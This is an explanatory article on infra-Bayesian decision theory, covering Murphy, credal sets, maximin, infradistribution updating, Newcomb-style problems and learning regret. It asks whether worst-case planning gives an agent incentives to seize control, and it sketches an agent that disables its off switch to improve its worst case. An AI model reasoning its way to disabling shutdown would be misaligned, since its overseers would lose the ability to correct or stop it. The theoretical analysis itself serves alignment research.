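# Infra-Bayesian agents and Murphy: does planning for the worst case lead an agent to seek power?

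## What is an infra-Bayesian agent, and what is Murphy?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should form beliefs and choose actions when the world is more complicated than any model the agent could hold. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), developed it with Alexander Appel. They first set it out in August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, published under the names "Diffractor" (Appel) and "Vanessa". For an ordinary Bayesian agent, each hypothesis is a single probability distribution, and the agent picks the plan with the best expected result. For an infra-Bayesian agent, each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent ranks each plan by its expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. The literature describes that distribution as the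 choice of an imagined adversary called "Murphy", after Murphy's law.

An agent that always plans for the worst might seem certain to want control over whatever could go wrong. Whether the mathematics supports this depends on details, starting with the problem Kosoy and Appel set out to solve.

### Where Bayesian guarantees give out

The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent repeatedly acts, observes what follows and collects reward. The agent's *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after any history of actions and observations. A *policy* specifies the agent's action for every history it might encounter. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of candidate environments and a probability for each (the *prior*), updates those probabilities as observations come in, and follows the policy with the highest expected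 utility.

This works well if the true environment is on the list with a probability above zero. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls that condition a "grain of truth". When it holds, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions guarantees that the agent's predictions come to match what happens, so long as the agent sticks to its policy. Without a grain of truth, the guarantee does not hold. Gelb gives the example of a forecaster who assumes that a sequence of coin flips comes from a coin of fixed but unknown bias. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the forecaster gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable approximation. Suppose instead that the runs double in length (one head, two tails, four heads,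 eight tails, and so on). At the end of a long run of heads, about two thirds of all flips so far have been heads, so the forecaster gives heads a probability of about 2/3 just as an even longer run of tails begins. The forecast never settles, and the periods when it is wrong keep getting longer.

*Nonrealizability* means that no hypothesis the agent can represent describes the true environment exactly. Kosoy and Appel argue that this is the normal condition of any agent in the real world. An agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each of them must require less computation than the agent as a whole. But the world contains the agent, and perhaps other, more complex agents. Two agents of equal computing power face the same obstacle when each tries to model the other. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy also argued, without using complexity theory,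 that an agent that heard a perfect prediction of its own next act could do the opposite. She said in the same interview that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

A commenter on Gelb's post pointed out a weakness in this argument, which is that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis it could never compute. For example, one function might give the size of the largest group of points in a network with a line between every pair, and another the size of the largest group with no lines between them. As far as anyone knows, both are infeasible to calculate for large networks. Yet a learner can tell which function it is dealing with by asking for the value of a single network that has every possible line. A reply accepted the example but called such cases contrived, since nobody is likely to write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible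 to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That answer seems sufficient, because infra-Bayesianism needs only the claim that a designer cannot count on the true hypothesis being among those the learner considers.

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

The remedy is to allow hypotheses that leave some things unspecified. For example, if every second bit in an infinite string is 0, an agent could notice and use this pattern without knowing what determines the other bits, which might come from a process too complex for it to compute. No single probability distribution can represent that state of knowledge, because it would also assign definite odds to the other bits. Averaging many distributions doesn't help, since the result is still a single distribution. The agent's knowledge can instead be represented by the set of all distributions under which every second bit is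 certain to be 0, with no restriction on the other bits.

*Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities. It is usually represented by a *credal set*, which *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) defines as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. Convexity means the set contains every mixture of its members. An agent that can rule out neither 0.3 nor 0.45, and cannot say which is more likely, has no grounds to rule out 0.4. Closedness means the set includes its boundary, so a worst member exists.

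The *lower expectation* of a quantity is its smallest expected value over all the distributions in the set. *Maximin* is the rule of choosing the policy whose utility has the highest lower expectation. Write *C* for the set of environments that a hypothesis allows, and EU(π, μ) for the expected utility of policy π in environment μ. The agent then chooses

> the policy π that maximises [ the minimum, over all μ in *C*, of EU(π, μ) ].

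An agent with several hypotheses can assign them ordinary probabilities and take a separate minimum within each, but one hypothesis is enough to show how the rule works.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learner. In a small example from the paper, the agent must choose between two bets, each of which pays 1 or nothing. It knows only that the first succeeds with a probability from 0.3 to 0.7, and the second with a probability from 0.4 to 0.8. The lower expectations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the maximin agent takes the second bet, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4.

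A Bayesian must turn the two intervals into a prior before choosing a bet. One who is sure that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 takes the first bet, but one who spreads belief evenly over both intervals expects 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second, and so takes the second, as the maximin agent does. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this. The Bayesian agents in their experiment had priors concentrated on single corners of the allowed region, so the comparison shows how much the result depends on the prior, not that a sensible Bayesian would have done worse.

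The maximin choice depends only on the lower ends of the intervals. If the first interval were [0.3, 0.99] and the second [0.4, 0.41], the agent would still take the second bet, because its worst case is 0.4 rather than 0.3. The Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over each interval would take the first bet, expecting 0.645 from it and 0.405 from the second.

The minimum is over distributions, not outcomes. Each bet can fail, so the worst outcome is zero either way, and an agent that considered only worst outcomes would have no reason to prefer either bet. The maximin agent can distinguish them because the hypothesis limits how unfavourable the odds can be, and for any fixed odds the agent averages over outcomes as a Bayesian would. The agent's pessimism therefore depends on the size of the set. If the set contains one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected-utility maximisation, and Aryal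 and colleagues confirmed in simulation that their agent then behaves identically to a Bayesian one. If the set contains every conceivable distribution, the rule judges each policy by its worst possible outcome.

### Murphy as the second player

Murphy is a name for the minimum in the formula. Appel and Kosoy use it to mean "whatever force is picking the worst-case environment", and note that an agent with no real adversary will do better than its guaranteed minimum. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign probabilities to certain matters, and judges each plan by the result it guarantees however those matters turn out. It can do this without believing that the world is hostile.

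One can also recast the worst-case rule as a two-player game, with Murphy as the agent's opponent. Gelb's *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* does so for agents that move through a series of states. In each state, the agent selects an action. Murphy (Gelb also uses "Nature") then selects a distribution over next states from the credal set that the hypothesis attaches to that state and action, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution. The game is zero-sum, so Murphy's only aim is to maximize the agent's loss, and he can make only the moves that the hypothesis allows.

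Gelb's example is a conservation group responsible for a tiger population. Each year the group can either run an anti-poaching programme or do nothing. If it runs the programme, the yearly probability of local extinction is 0.06. If it does nothing, the probability depends on how well the remaining subpopulations are connected, which is hard to measure, so the group knows only that the probability is between 0.08 and 0.2. Murphy then picks 0.2, but he has no choice when the group runs the programme, because the hypothesis allows only one probability. How much choice Murphy has therefore depends on what the agent does, which will matter for the question of control.

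Murphy also knows the agent's policy when choosing, so the theory can handle opponents who anticipate the agent. A second example from Gelb illustrates this. A predictor called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask, each with a 1/2 chance that the answer is yes. The player can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or decline. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, so he sees a bet slightly in his favour and accepts. But Omega foresees his answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only if he would be right about both questions. If their answers are independent, that happens a quarter of the time, and his expected result is a quarter of $1.10 minus three quarters of $1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, needs no theory of how Omega chooses, because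 her credal set leaves that entirely open. Every betting policy has a negative lower expectation and declining has a value of zero, so she declines. Bob could also avoid the loss by dropping his assumption about cause and effect, but Gelb argues that he would then have to believe in a rather odd causal structure.

Murphy can also control any randomness the agent uses. Many theories give agents a private source of randomness, which an agent facing a predictor might use to try to stay unpredictable. Appel and Kosoy instead use deterministic policies and treat any random number generator as part of the environment, so it may be biased, insecure or missing. The agent cannot rely on it unless the hypothesis guarantees that the generator works.

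### Why the worst case?

Kosoy's reason for the rule is that it guarantees a minimum expected utility. If the best policy has a lower expectation of *v* and the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected utility in that environment is at least *v*, because *v* is the minimum over the set. The agent does not have to know which environment is the true one, or be able to compute it. This addresses the problem of nonrealizability fairly directly, by replacing the condition that one hypothesis be exactly right with the much weaker condition that some hypothesis be true, even if incomplete. An agent that planned for the *best* case would have no comparable guarantee, since the maximum over the set is only an upper bound on its expected utility.

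Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of the theory, was not convinced that planning for the worst case is necessary. He suspected that infra-Bayesianism gets its results by not averaging over some uncertainties, and that a best-case rule with suitable changes elsewhere might give the same results. Risk aversion could be one motive for using the worst case, but risk-averse people do not reason about literal worst cases, and he saw no result in the founding posts that depended on risk aversion. Kosoy replied by pointing to the guarantee, and Shah accepted that part of her answer. She also argued that maximin is closer to risk aversion than it looks, because the theory's mathematical objects are equivalent to a broad family of risk-averse ways of valuing gambles.

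Shah still worried that an agent's beliefs ought to reflect reality, and that caution is a separate matter. Suppose that another agent writes every second bit of a sequence, and you suspect that it slightly favours 1. A cautious person might place a small bet on 1, but an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet on them. One can reply that this agent has the wrong credal set, and that it would accept a bet on 1 at even odds if it put the probability of a 1 between 0.51 and 0.6. But this concedes that the width of the set reflects both information about the world and a degree of caution, and somebody has to choose that width. The guarantee doesn't help with the choice, because it holds for wide and narrow sets alike, and with a very wide set the guaranteed *v* may be almost worthless.

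### Ancestry

Most of the ingredients are older than infra-Bayesianism. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing statistical procedures by their worst-case expected loss, treating this as a zero-sum game between the statistician and Nature. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who coined the term "credal set", has defended imprecise probabilities as a way to represent belief since the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. For Levi, declining to give a single probability can express a clear judgement that the evidence does not support one. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gave the field a standard mathematical treatment.

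The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a puzzle for economists about behaviour, in the form that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. An urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, yet would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Ranking bets by their lower expectations fits both. If the chance of blue can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, a bet that pays 1 has a lower expectation of 1/3 on red, 0 on blue, 2/3 on "not red" and 1/3 on "not blue". Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised this way of choosing in 1989 as *maxmin expected utility*. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short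 list of axioms chooses as if maximising the minimum expected utility over a closed, convex set of priors.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offer a rival explanation of the Ellsberg choices that has some bearing on Murphy. They suggest that people apply a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where someone who offers you a bet probably knows something you don't. On this account, the adversary is an opponent the bettor actually suspects, and ordinary probabilities can model that suspicion.

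By 2005, operations researchers were already using robust Markov decision processes to plan against worst-case transition probabilities. Kosoy, who told AXRP that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she began, describes the main novelty of her work as the connection to reinforcement learning, which studies agents that act repeatedly and learn, with provable bounds on how much they lose while learning. She and Appel also had to generalise credal sets to *infradistributions*, so that an agent that updates on evidence still carries out its original plan. By their own account, Kosoy originated nearly all the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote the posts and fleshed out the proofs. The founding post's notation is out of date, so it now links newcomers to Gelb's sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. The work is still mostly theoretical. The learner that Aryal and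 colleagues built handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it cannot yet plan a sequence of steps towards any goal, including power.

### Control and self-protection

An agent has a *control incentive* if its goal and beliefs give it a reason to take control of part of its environment. It has a *self-protective incentive* if they give it a reason to prevent others from switching it off or altering it. An agent can have either incentive without wanting power for its own sake or fearing death. A maximin agent has a control incentive whenever the best policy that takes control of something has a greater lower expectation than the best policy that leaves that thing alone.

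Planning against Murphy might lead an agent to seek power because Murphy may determine whatever the agent does not. The conservation group gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 1, the group looks only one year ahead, and the anti-poaching programme costs some fraction of that loss. Planning against Murphy, the group compares 0.06 plus the cost with 0.2, so it will accept a cost of up to 0.14. A Bayesian group that took the middle of the range, 0.14, as its estimate for doing nothing would accept only up to 0.08. Both groups have a reason to intervene, but planning for the worst case raises the acceptable cost by 0.06, entirely because of the range that inaction leaves open. If the threat were an off switch instead of poachers, and the hypothesis didn't specify when the operators would press it, Murphy would press it at the most damaging moment. An agent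 that could reliably disable the switch might then guarantee itself a better worst case.

That claim depends heavily on the word "reliably". Murphy may also choose what happens after an attempt to take control, if the hypothesis leaves that open. Ingrid's opponent really was trying to beat her, and she could not control which question Omega asked, so her best response to the worst case was to keep her dollar and not play.

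## What stops Murphy from making every plan worthless?

Ingrid could at least decline to bet, but an agent facing a less restricted Murphy may have no safe option. A reader of Appel and Kosoy's founding post gave the example of a chess game in which the agent knows only that the board position must be legal. Murphy can then answer any move with a position in which the agent has already lost. Every move has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason under the maximin rule to prefer one move to another.

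Appel agreed that such a hypothesis is too loose to produce interesting behaviour. A useful hypothesis has to restrict Murphy in a way that depends on what the agent does, as the ordinary rules of chess would. If Murphy can change the board only by making one legal move for the other side, some of the agent's moves guarantee better outcomes than others, and planning for the worst case amounts to playing well against a strong opponent.

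A hypothesis can also let Murphy's earlier choices limit his later ones. Suppose the agent bets on coin flips. If Murphy must pick a bias at the start and keep it, an agent that uses the forecasting rule from Gelb's coin example will do about as well in the long run as that bias allows. If he can pick a new bias for every flip, past flips don't help predict future ones, and no betting strategy helps. The chance of heads on any single flip can be anything from 0 to 1 in both cases, so the results differ only because having to keep the same bias limits Murphy's later choices.

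### Weighing hypotheses or merging them

An agent that considers many hypotheses will probably have some under which it is doomed whatever it does. Their effect depends on how the agent combines them with the rest. In a *prior mixture*, each hypothesis has an ordinary probability as its weight, and Murphy chooses separately inside each. Write V₁(π) for the lower expectation of utility that policy π has under hypothesis 1, w₁ for the weight of that hypothesis, and so on. The value of the policy is then

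> V(π) = w₀V₀(π) + w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + …

Now suppose that hypothesis 0 gives every policy the same value *c*. To choose between two policies π and π′, the agent needs only the difference between their values:

> V(π) − V(π′) = w₀(*c* − *c*) + w₁[V₁(π) − V₁(π′)] + w₂[V₂(π) − V₂(π′)] + …
>
> = w₁[V₁(π) − V₁(π′)] + w₂[V₂(π) − V₂(π′)] + …

Hypothesis 0 may greatly lower the agent's expectations, but it lowers them equally for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses.

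A *Knightian union* merges the hypotheses into one set without weights, so V(π) is the smallest of V₀(π), V₁(π), V₂(π) and so on. If *c* is lower than anything the other hypotheses guarantee, every policy has the value *c*, as in the hopeless chess game. Aryal and colleagues, whose program can build beliefs either way, define both operations in terms of sets. In a mixture, Murphy must pick one member from every hypothesis, and the fixed weights average his picks. In a union, he picks one member from the whole pool and can ignore every hypothesis but the worst.

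In a discussion under the founding post, a reader imagined an agent playing a row of slot machines in a world where a meteor might come through the ceiling at any time, and wanted the agent to be able to ignore the meteor. Appel replied that something close to this happens already. Suppose the agent gives 95% probability to the hypothesis that the game works as normal and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Under the second hypothesis, Murphy sends the meteor and the agent dies whichever machine it plays, so that hypothesis doesn't affect its choice. A "meteor of bliss" that made everything wonderful forever wouldn't affect the choice either, for the same reason.

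The reply was that a meteor doesn't make all actions equal. Pleasure and tearful goodbyes would still be worth something, so an agent with Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would spend a lot of its time on goodbyes. Appel accepted this for a union but not for a mixture. Suppose, for illustration, that playing the machines is worth 1 if no meteor comes and 0 if one does, while a day of goodbyes is worth 0.2 without the meteor and 0.1 with it. Under a union, playing guarantees 0 and goodbyes guarantee 0.1, so the agent says goodbye. Under a mixture with 5% weight on the meteor, playing is worth 0.95 and goodbyes are worth 0.195, so it plays. The weight on the meteor would have to exceed 8/9 for goodbyes to be the better choice. The meteor can still affect small decisions, such as whether to call your parents (Appel's example), because the agent will take a precaution that sacrifices almost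 nothing if the meteor never comes.

A hypothesis drops out of the agent's decision only if the agent's choices make no difference to its worst case. Suppose Murphy ruins everything under one hypothesis unless the agent takes a particular sequence of actions, and other hypotheses require different sequences. All of these hypotheses still affect the decision, and if the stakes are equal, the agent follows the sequence required by the one with the greatest weight. Appel noted that AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent, behaves similarly. Hypotheses under which taking control would improve the worst case also affect the decision. In one from the same discussion, the agent can limit the damage by burning energy before Murphy can use it.

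Another reader was suspicious of choosing policies by their worst case at all, since people don't choose what to do on the basis that they might die of a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent wouldn't either. Its prior can include a hypothesis that caps the probability of a stroke in the next few seconds, and the agent can learn that hypothesis and plan accordingly. She summed up the theory by saying that the agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

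This seems right, but what counts as unknowable depends on the agent's hypotheses. If none of them limits the probability of a stroke, Murphy can cause one under all of them, even though any doctor could have estimated that probability. If the agent is doomed under some hypotheses whatever it does, those hypotheses drop out of its decision harmlessly only when its choices matter under another one.

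The agent's weights also need justifying, since it is odd that an agent too ignorant to assign probabilities within a hypothesis can assign them to whole hypotheses. Kosoy, replying to a reader of Gelb's sequence, suggested imagining a prior over complete descriptions of the world that favours simple ones. That prior would be too hard to compute with, but one can replace each description with a looser, manageable hypothesis that is true whenever the description is, and give it the description's probability. The weights can also express how well the agent ought to do under each hypothesis, with more allowance for complex ones, which are harder to learn. Neither argument settles the exact numbers, and a designer may be tempted to avoid the problem by using a union.

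Aryal and colleagues measured how much an agent can lose that way. Their agents chose repeatedly between two arms of a slot machine, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but it combined safe and risky worlds in a Knightian union. Regret was the shortfall from the best policy for an agent that knew the true world. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6. A Bayesian with the correct prior did equally well, but one that thought only 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of 609.6.

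When only 1% of worlds were risky, the union led to high regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, the expected loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times, while a Bayesian with the correct prior had a median regret of 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided every catastrophe, but the Bayesian's catastrophe rate was only 1.5%. If the infra-Bayesian agent had used weights instead of the union, it would have been a Bayesian, and its performance would have depended on its prior.

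### Updating on evidence

So far the agent has chosen a policy before seeing anything. It also needs a way to revise its beliefs as evidence comes in, and the obvious way fails. Suppose a hypothesis allows two distributions, A and B, along with their mixtures, which never change the minimum expected reward. A red light comes on with probability 0.5 under A and 0.01 under B. If the light stays off, the agent receives a reward of 0.6. If it comes on, the agent must press one of two buttons. The left button gives 1 under A and 0 under B, and the right button gives 0.2 under A and 1 under B.

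Before anything happens, a plan to press left is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 under A, and 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 under B, so it guarantees 0.594. A plan to press right is worth 0.4 under A and 0.604 under B, so it guarantees only 0.4, and the agent therefore plans to press left.

Then the light comes on. If the agent applies Bayes's rule to A and B separately and takes the worst case of the results, pressing left guarantees 0 and pressing right guarantees 0.2, so it abandons its plan and presses right. This is clearly a mistake, because the light was fifty times as likely under A as under B, and the agent ignores that evidence in favor of A.

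The problem remains if each distribution shrinks in proportion to the probability it gave the evidence and is not scaled back up to 1. A then has a total of 0.5 and B a total of 0.01. This would be enough if the agent averaged over A and B, since B would hardly count. But the agent takes a minimum, and shrinking B makes it more likely to be the minimum. No button can now be worth more than 0.01 under B, so Murphy favours the distribution that the evidence counts against.

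The missing piece is the value each distribution gave to the branch where the light stayed off. B gave that branch a probability of 0.99, so nearly all the value of either plan under B came from it. Infra-Bayesian agents keep a record of this value by replacing each distribution with a pair (*m*, *b*), where *m* is a measure (a distribution whose total need not be 1) and *b* is a constant. The value of a policy under the pair is its expected utility according to *m*, plus *b*. An *infradistribution* is a set of such pairs, subject to conditions such as closedness and convexity, and Murphy picks the pair with the lowest value.

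At the start, *b* is zero and *m* is an ordinary distribution. When evidence arrives, the agent scales *m* by the likelihood of the evidence, which removes the part of *m* where something else would have happened. It then works out what its policy would have earned in the removed part and adds that amount to *b*. In the example, A becomes a measure with a total of 0.5 and a *b* of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, while B becomes a measure with a total of 0.01 and a *b* of 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. The three methods compare as follows:

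| Method, once the light is on | Left: under A, under B | Right: under A, under B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update A and B separately | 1, 0 | 0.2, 1 | Right |
| Scale by likelihood only | 0.5, 0 | 0.1, 0.01 | Right |
| Scale by likelihood and keep *b* | 0.8, 0.594 | 0.4, 0.604 | Left |

The numbers in the last row are exactly those of the original plan. After seeing the evidence, the agent ranks its remaining options as it did beforehand, a property called *dynamic consistency*. According to Kosoy, Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993.

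Finally, the agent rescales the values. It subtracts one constant from every value and divides by another, so that a policy certain to earn 0 from then on has a value of 0, and one certain to earn 1 has a value of 1. This doesn't change how the policies rank. In the example, the agent would subtract 0.3, the guarantee if it earned nothing after the light. The guarantee if it earned 1 after the light is 0.604, so the agent would then divide by the difference, 0.304. The divisor measures how much the guarantee still depends on what the agent earns from then on.

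To update a prior mixture, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by that hypothesis's divisor, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For a hypothesis with only one distribution, the divisor is the probability of the evidence, so Bayes's rule is a special case. If nothing that happens after the evidence could change a hypothesis's guarantee, its divisor is zero and it loses all its weight. So the agent doesn't give up when the evidence makes one hypothesis hopeless, as long as its actions still matter under another.

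### No reason to bind its later self

Dynamic consistency removes one motive for control, the wish to restrict one's own future choices. An agent that updated A and B separately would have this motive, because it could foresee that it would press right if the light came on, which would reduce its guarantee from 0.594 to 0.4. At the start, it would therefore give up as much as 0.194 of that guarantee to have the right button disconnected. An agent that keeps track of *b* would give up nothing, since it will press left anyway.

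This result covers only changes of mind that come from the agent's own updating, while its utility function and hypotheses stay the same. It does not cover an outsider who wants to alter the agent. It also depends on the agent following the full rule. Kosoy expects that practical learning algorithms might use a simplified one, and any resulting inconsistency could give the agent some reason to bind itself.

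Some readers doubted that dynamic consistency was worth having. Once the red light is on, pressing right guarantees 0.2 and pressing left guarantees nothing, so it's unclear why the agent should care what its earlier self preferred. One reader raised this objection to a similar example in the founding post. Kosoy replied that one could object to Bayes's rule in the same way, since priors are subjective and nothing forces a person's present beliefs to follow from past ones. She accepts the rule because the theory's guarantees concern value as judged from the prior, so an agent designed to meet them should stick to that prior. She allowed that an earlier self might sometimes trust its later self's reasoning more than its own, for example because the later self has run more computations. An agent that trusts its later self in this way has no reason to bind it.

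Another doubt was whether the requirement is too strong for an agent of limited intelligence that sometimes fundamentally changes its picture of the world. The usual argument for consistency is that someone could exploit an inconsistent agent through a series of bets, but this argument is weaker if the agent never returns to a situation like the one it started from. The objection seems reasonable, and it limits how far one can rely on the agent having no motive to bind itself. The result doesn't cover an agent that expects to replace its hypotheses, not just reweigh them.

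### When Murphy responds to the policy

A hypothesis can also let Murphy's options depend on the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Newcomb's problem is the standard test. In the version Aryal and colleagues used, the agent may take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both gets the agent $1 more, but if the predictor is reliable, agents that take both find the opaque box empty.

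The infra-Bayesian approach treats a hypothesis as a function that assigns each policy a set of distributions over complete histories. With a perfect predictor, taking one box leads only to a history worth $10 and taking both leads only to a history worth $1, so the agent takes one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one is better when α is above 0.55. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built chose the better policy both above and below that threshold. They had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment tested how it chose, not whether it could learn.

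Most of reinforcement learning, however, deals with environments that respond to actions and not to policies. Appel and Kosoy's "Nirvana trick" turns an environment that responds to policies into a set of environments that respond only to actions, and *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later post in their sequence, develops it formally. The trick uses a separate environment for each prediction. In one, the predictor expected the agent to take one box, so the opaque box is full. In the other, it expected the agent to take both, so the opaque box is empty. With no further rule, Murphy would always choose the environment with the empty box, and the agent would take both boxes to be sure of $1. The trick therefore adds a rule that the agent receives infinite reward if it ever acts differently from the environment's prediction. Murphy wants to keep the reward low, so he always chooses the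 environment with the correct prediction. Taking one box then guarantees $10, and taking both guarantees $1.

The agent never collects the infinite reward and gains nothing by trying to surprise the predictor. The reward's only purpose is to exclude impossible cases from the minimum. Appel later found that it doesn't have to be specified separately. If a policy contradicts a prediction, the set of possible histories is empty, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention.

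Policy-dependence and the constant *b* work together in the counterfactual mugging problem. Omega flips a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $10. Omega says that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $100, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. A Bayesian who updates on tails sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. Before the flip, however, a policy of paying was worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. When an infra-Bayesian agent considers that policy after seeing tails, *b* still includes the $50 from the heads branch, so the agent pays.

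The Nirvana trick works only if the agent has some chance of proving a wrong prediction wrong. Suppose you are stranded in the desert, and a driver will rescue you only if she predicts that you will pay her afterwards. If she wrongly predicts that you won't, you die without being able to show her the mistake. Appel worked through a case in which her predictions are 99% accurate, death is worth 0, and survival is worth 0.4 if you pay and 0.5 if you don't. Calculated directly, paying is worth 0.396 and not paying is worth 0.005. But a version of the trick that replaces the infinite reward with a reward of 1, which fits better with learning theory, gives values of 0.01 and 0.005. The agent still pays, but the margin is so narrow that a small change to the problem could make it choose wrongly. With an infinite reward, even a 1% chance of exposing the mistake is enough, but if the driver predicts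 perfectly, there is no such chance and the trick fails. A hypothesis that assigns histories directly to policies can still represent the problem correctly.

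## Does the agent's pessimism fade as it learns?

The conservation group from earlier would give up as much as 0.14 for its anti-poaching programme, because the yearly risk of extinction without the programme could be as high as 0.2. If the group learned that the risk was 0.1, it would give up only 0.04. Learning can therefore weaken a control incentive if evidence can reduce the uncertainty behind it.

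Learning theorists measure success by *regret*, the shortfall between what an agent earns and a benchmark. In the infra-Bayesian case, the benchmark is the maximin value of the hypothesis that holds. This is the most the agent could guarantee itself if it knew that hypothesis but did not know what Murphy would do within it. Over T rounds,

> regret = T × (maximin value per round of the true hypothesis) − (expected total reward),

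where Murphy makes the total reward as low as the hypothesis allows. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call a problem learnable if some policy keeps regret below a constant multiple of T^p, for some p less than 1, whichever hypothesis is true. The average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero.

### Two coins

The two coins from earlier illustrate this benchmark. Suppose an agent calls a coin flip each round and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first coin has a fixed bias that the agent doesn't know. The agent has one hypothesis for each possible bias, and Murphy has no choice within any of them. If the chance of heads is 0.7, the benchmark is 0.7 a round, which the agent can approach by calling whichever side has come up more often so far.

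With the second coin, Murphy can pick a new bias for every flip after seeing the agent's call. The agent has only one hypothesis, which allows any chance of heads from 0 to 1 on each flip, so it has nothing to learn. Murphy can make every call wrong, so the benchmark is zero. Every policy meets that benchmark, so the agent has no regret. If the agent could take a guaranteed 0.1 each round instead of calling, it would always do so, even after a thousand heads in a row.

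Many problems combine the two kinds of uncertainty. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that sets a small city's traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the traffic lights themselves. The traffic on a third road also has a fixed average. The algorithm can learn both averages, but Murphy chooses the split afresh each day, so the algorithm keeps planning for the worst split however long it runs.

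An agent might also consider both coin hypotheses at once. If the coin has a fixed bias of 0.7, the unrestricted hypothesis is also true, since it allows Murphy to pick 0.7 every time. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis must do at least about as well as the highest benchmark among the true ones, which here is 0.7. The agent therefore takes advantage of an environment that isn't adversarial, even though it plans for the worst case. But this depends on the agent having considered a fixed bias. If it had considered only the unrestricted coin, it could have earned nothing and still met its guarantee.

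How the agent combines its hypotheses also matters. If it merges all the fixed biases in a Knightian union, alternating between heads and tails earns an average of 0.5 whatever the bias, and no policy can guarantee more, because the bias might be exactly 0.5. The maximin rule therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer a policy that learns to one that alternates forever.

A prior mixture gives the agent a reason to learn. Suppose the agent has finitely many hypotheses, and some learning policy has regret of at most *r* under each of them. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value under the mixture, which is also the policy with the lowest weighted sum of regrets. That sum is at most *r*, because the learning policy's sum is at most *r*. Regrets can't be negative, so the agent's regret under a hypothesis with weight *w* is at most *r*/*w*. The agent will therefore learn whenever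 learning is possible, but the guarantee is weaker for hypotheses with little prior weight.

### How fast can it learn?

Kosoy's 2024 results concern *bandit problems*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions, called "arms". A hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm. Each round, the agent picks an arm, Murphy picks a distribution from that arm's set, and the agent observes an outcome, which can include more than its reward.

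Kosoy's learning algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It keeps track of the hypotheses that still fit the data, finds the one with the highest maximin value and plays the best arm under that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the agent is already playing the arm with the best guarantee. If it is false and the arm pays less than it should, the outcomes eventually rule it out. So a learner can be pessimistic about what Murphy will do within each hypothesis and still explore. After N rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

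> R × (1/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N + D_Z² × C.

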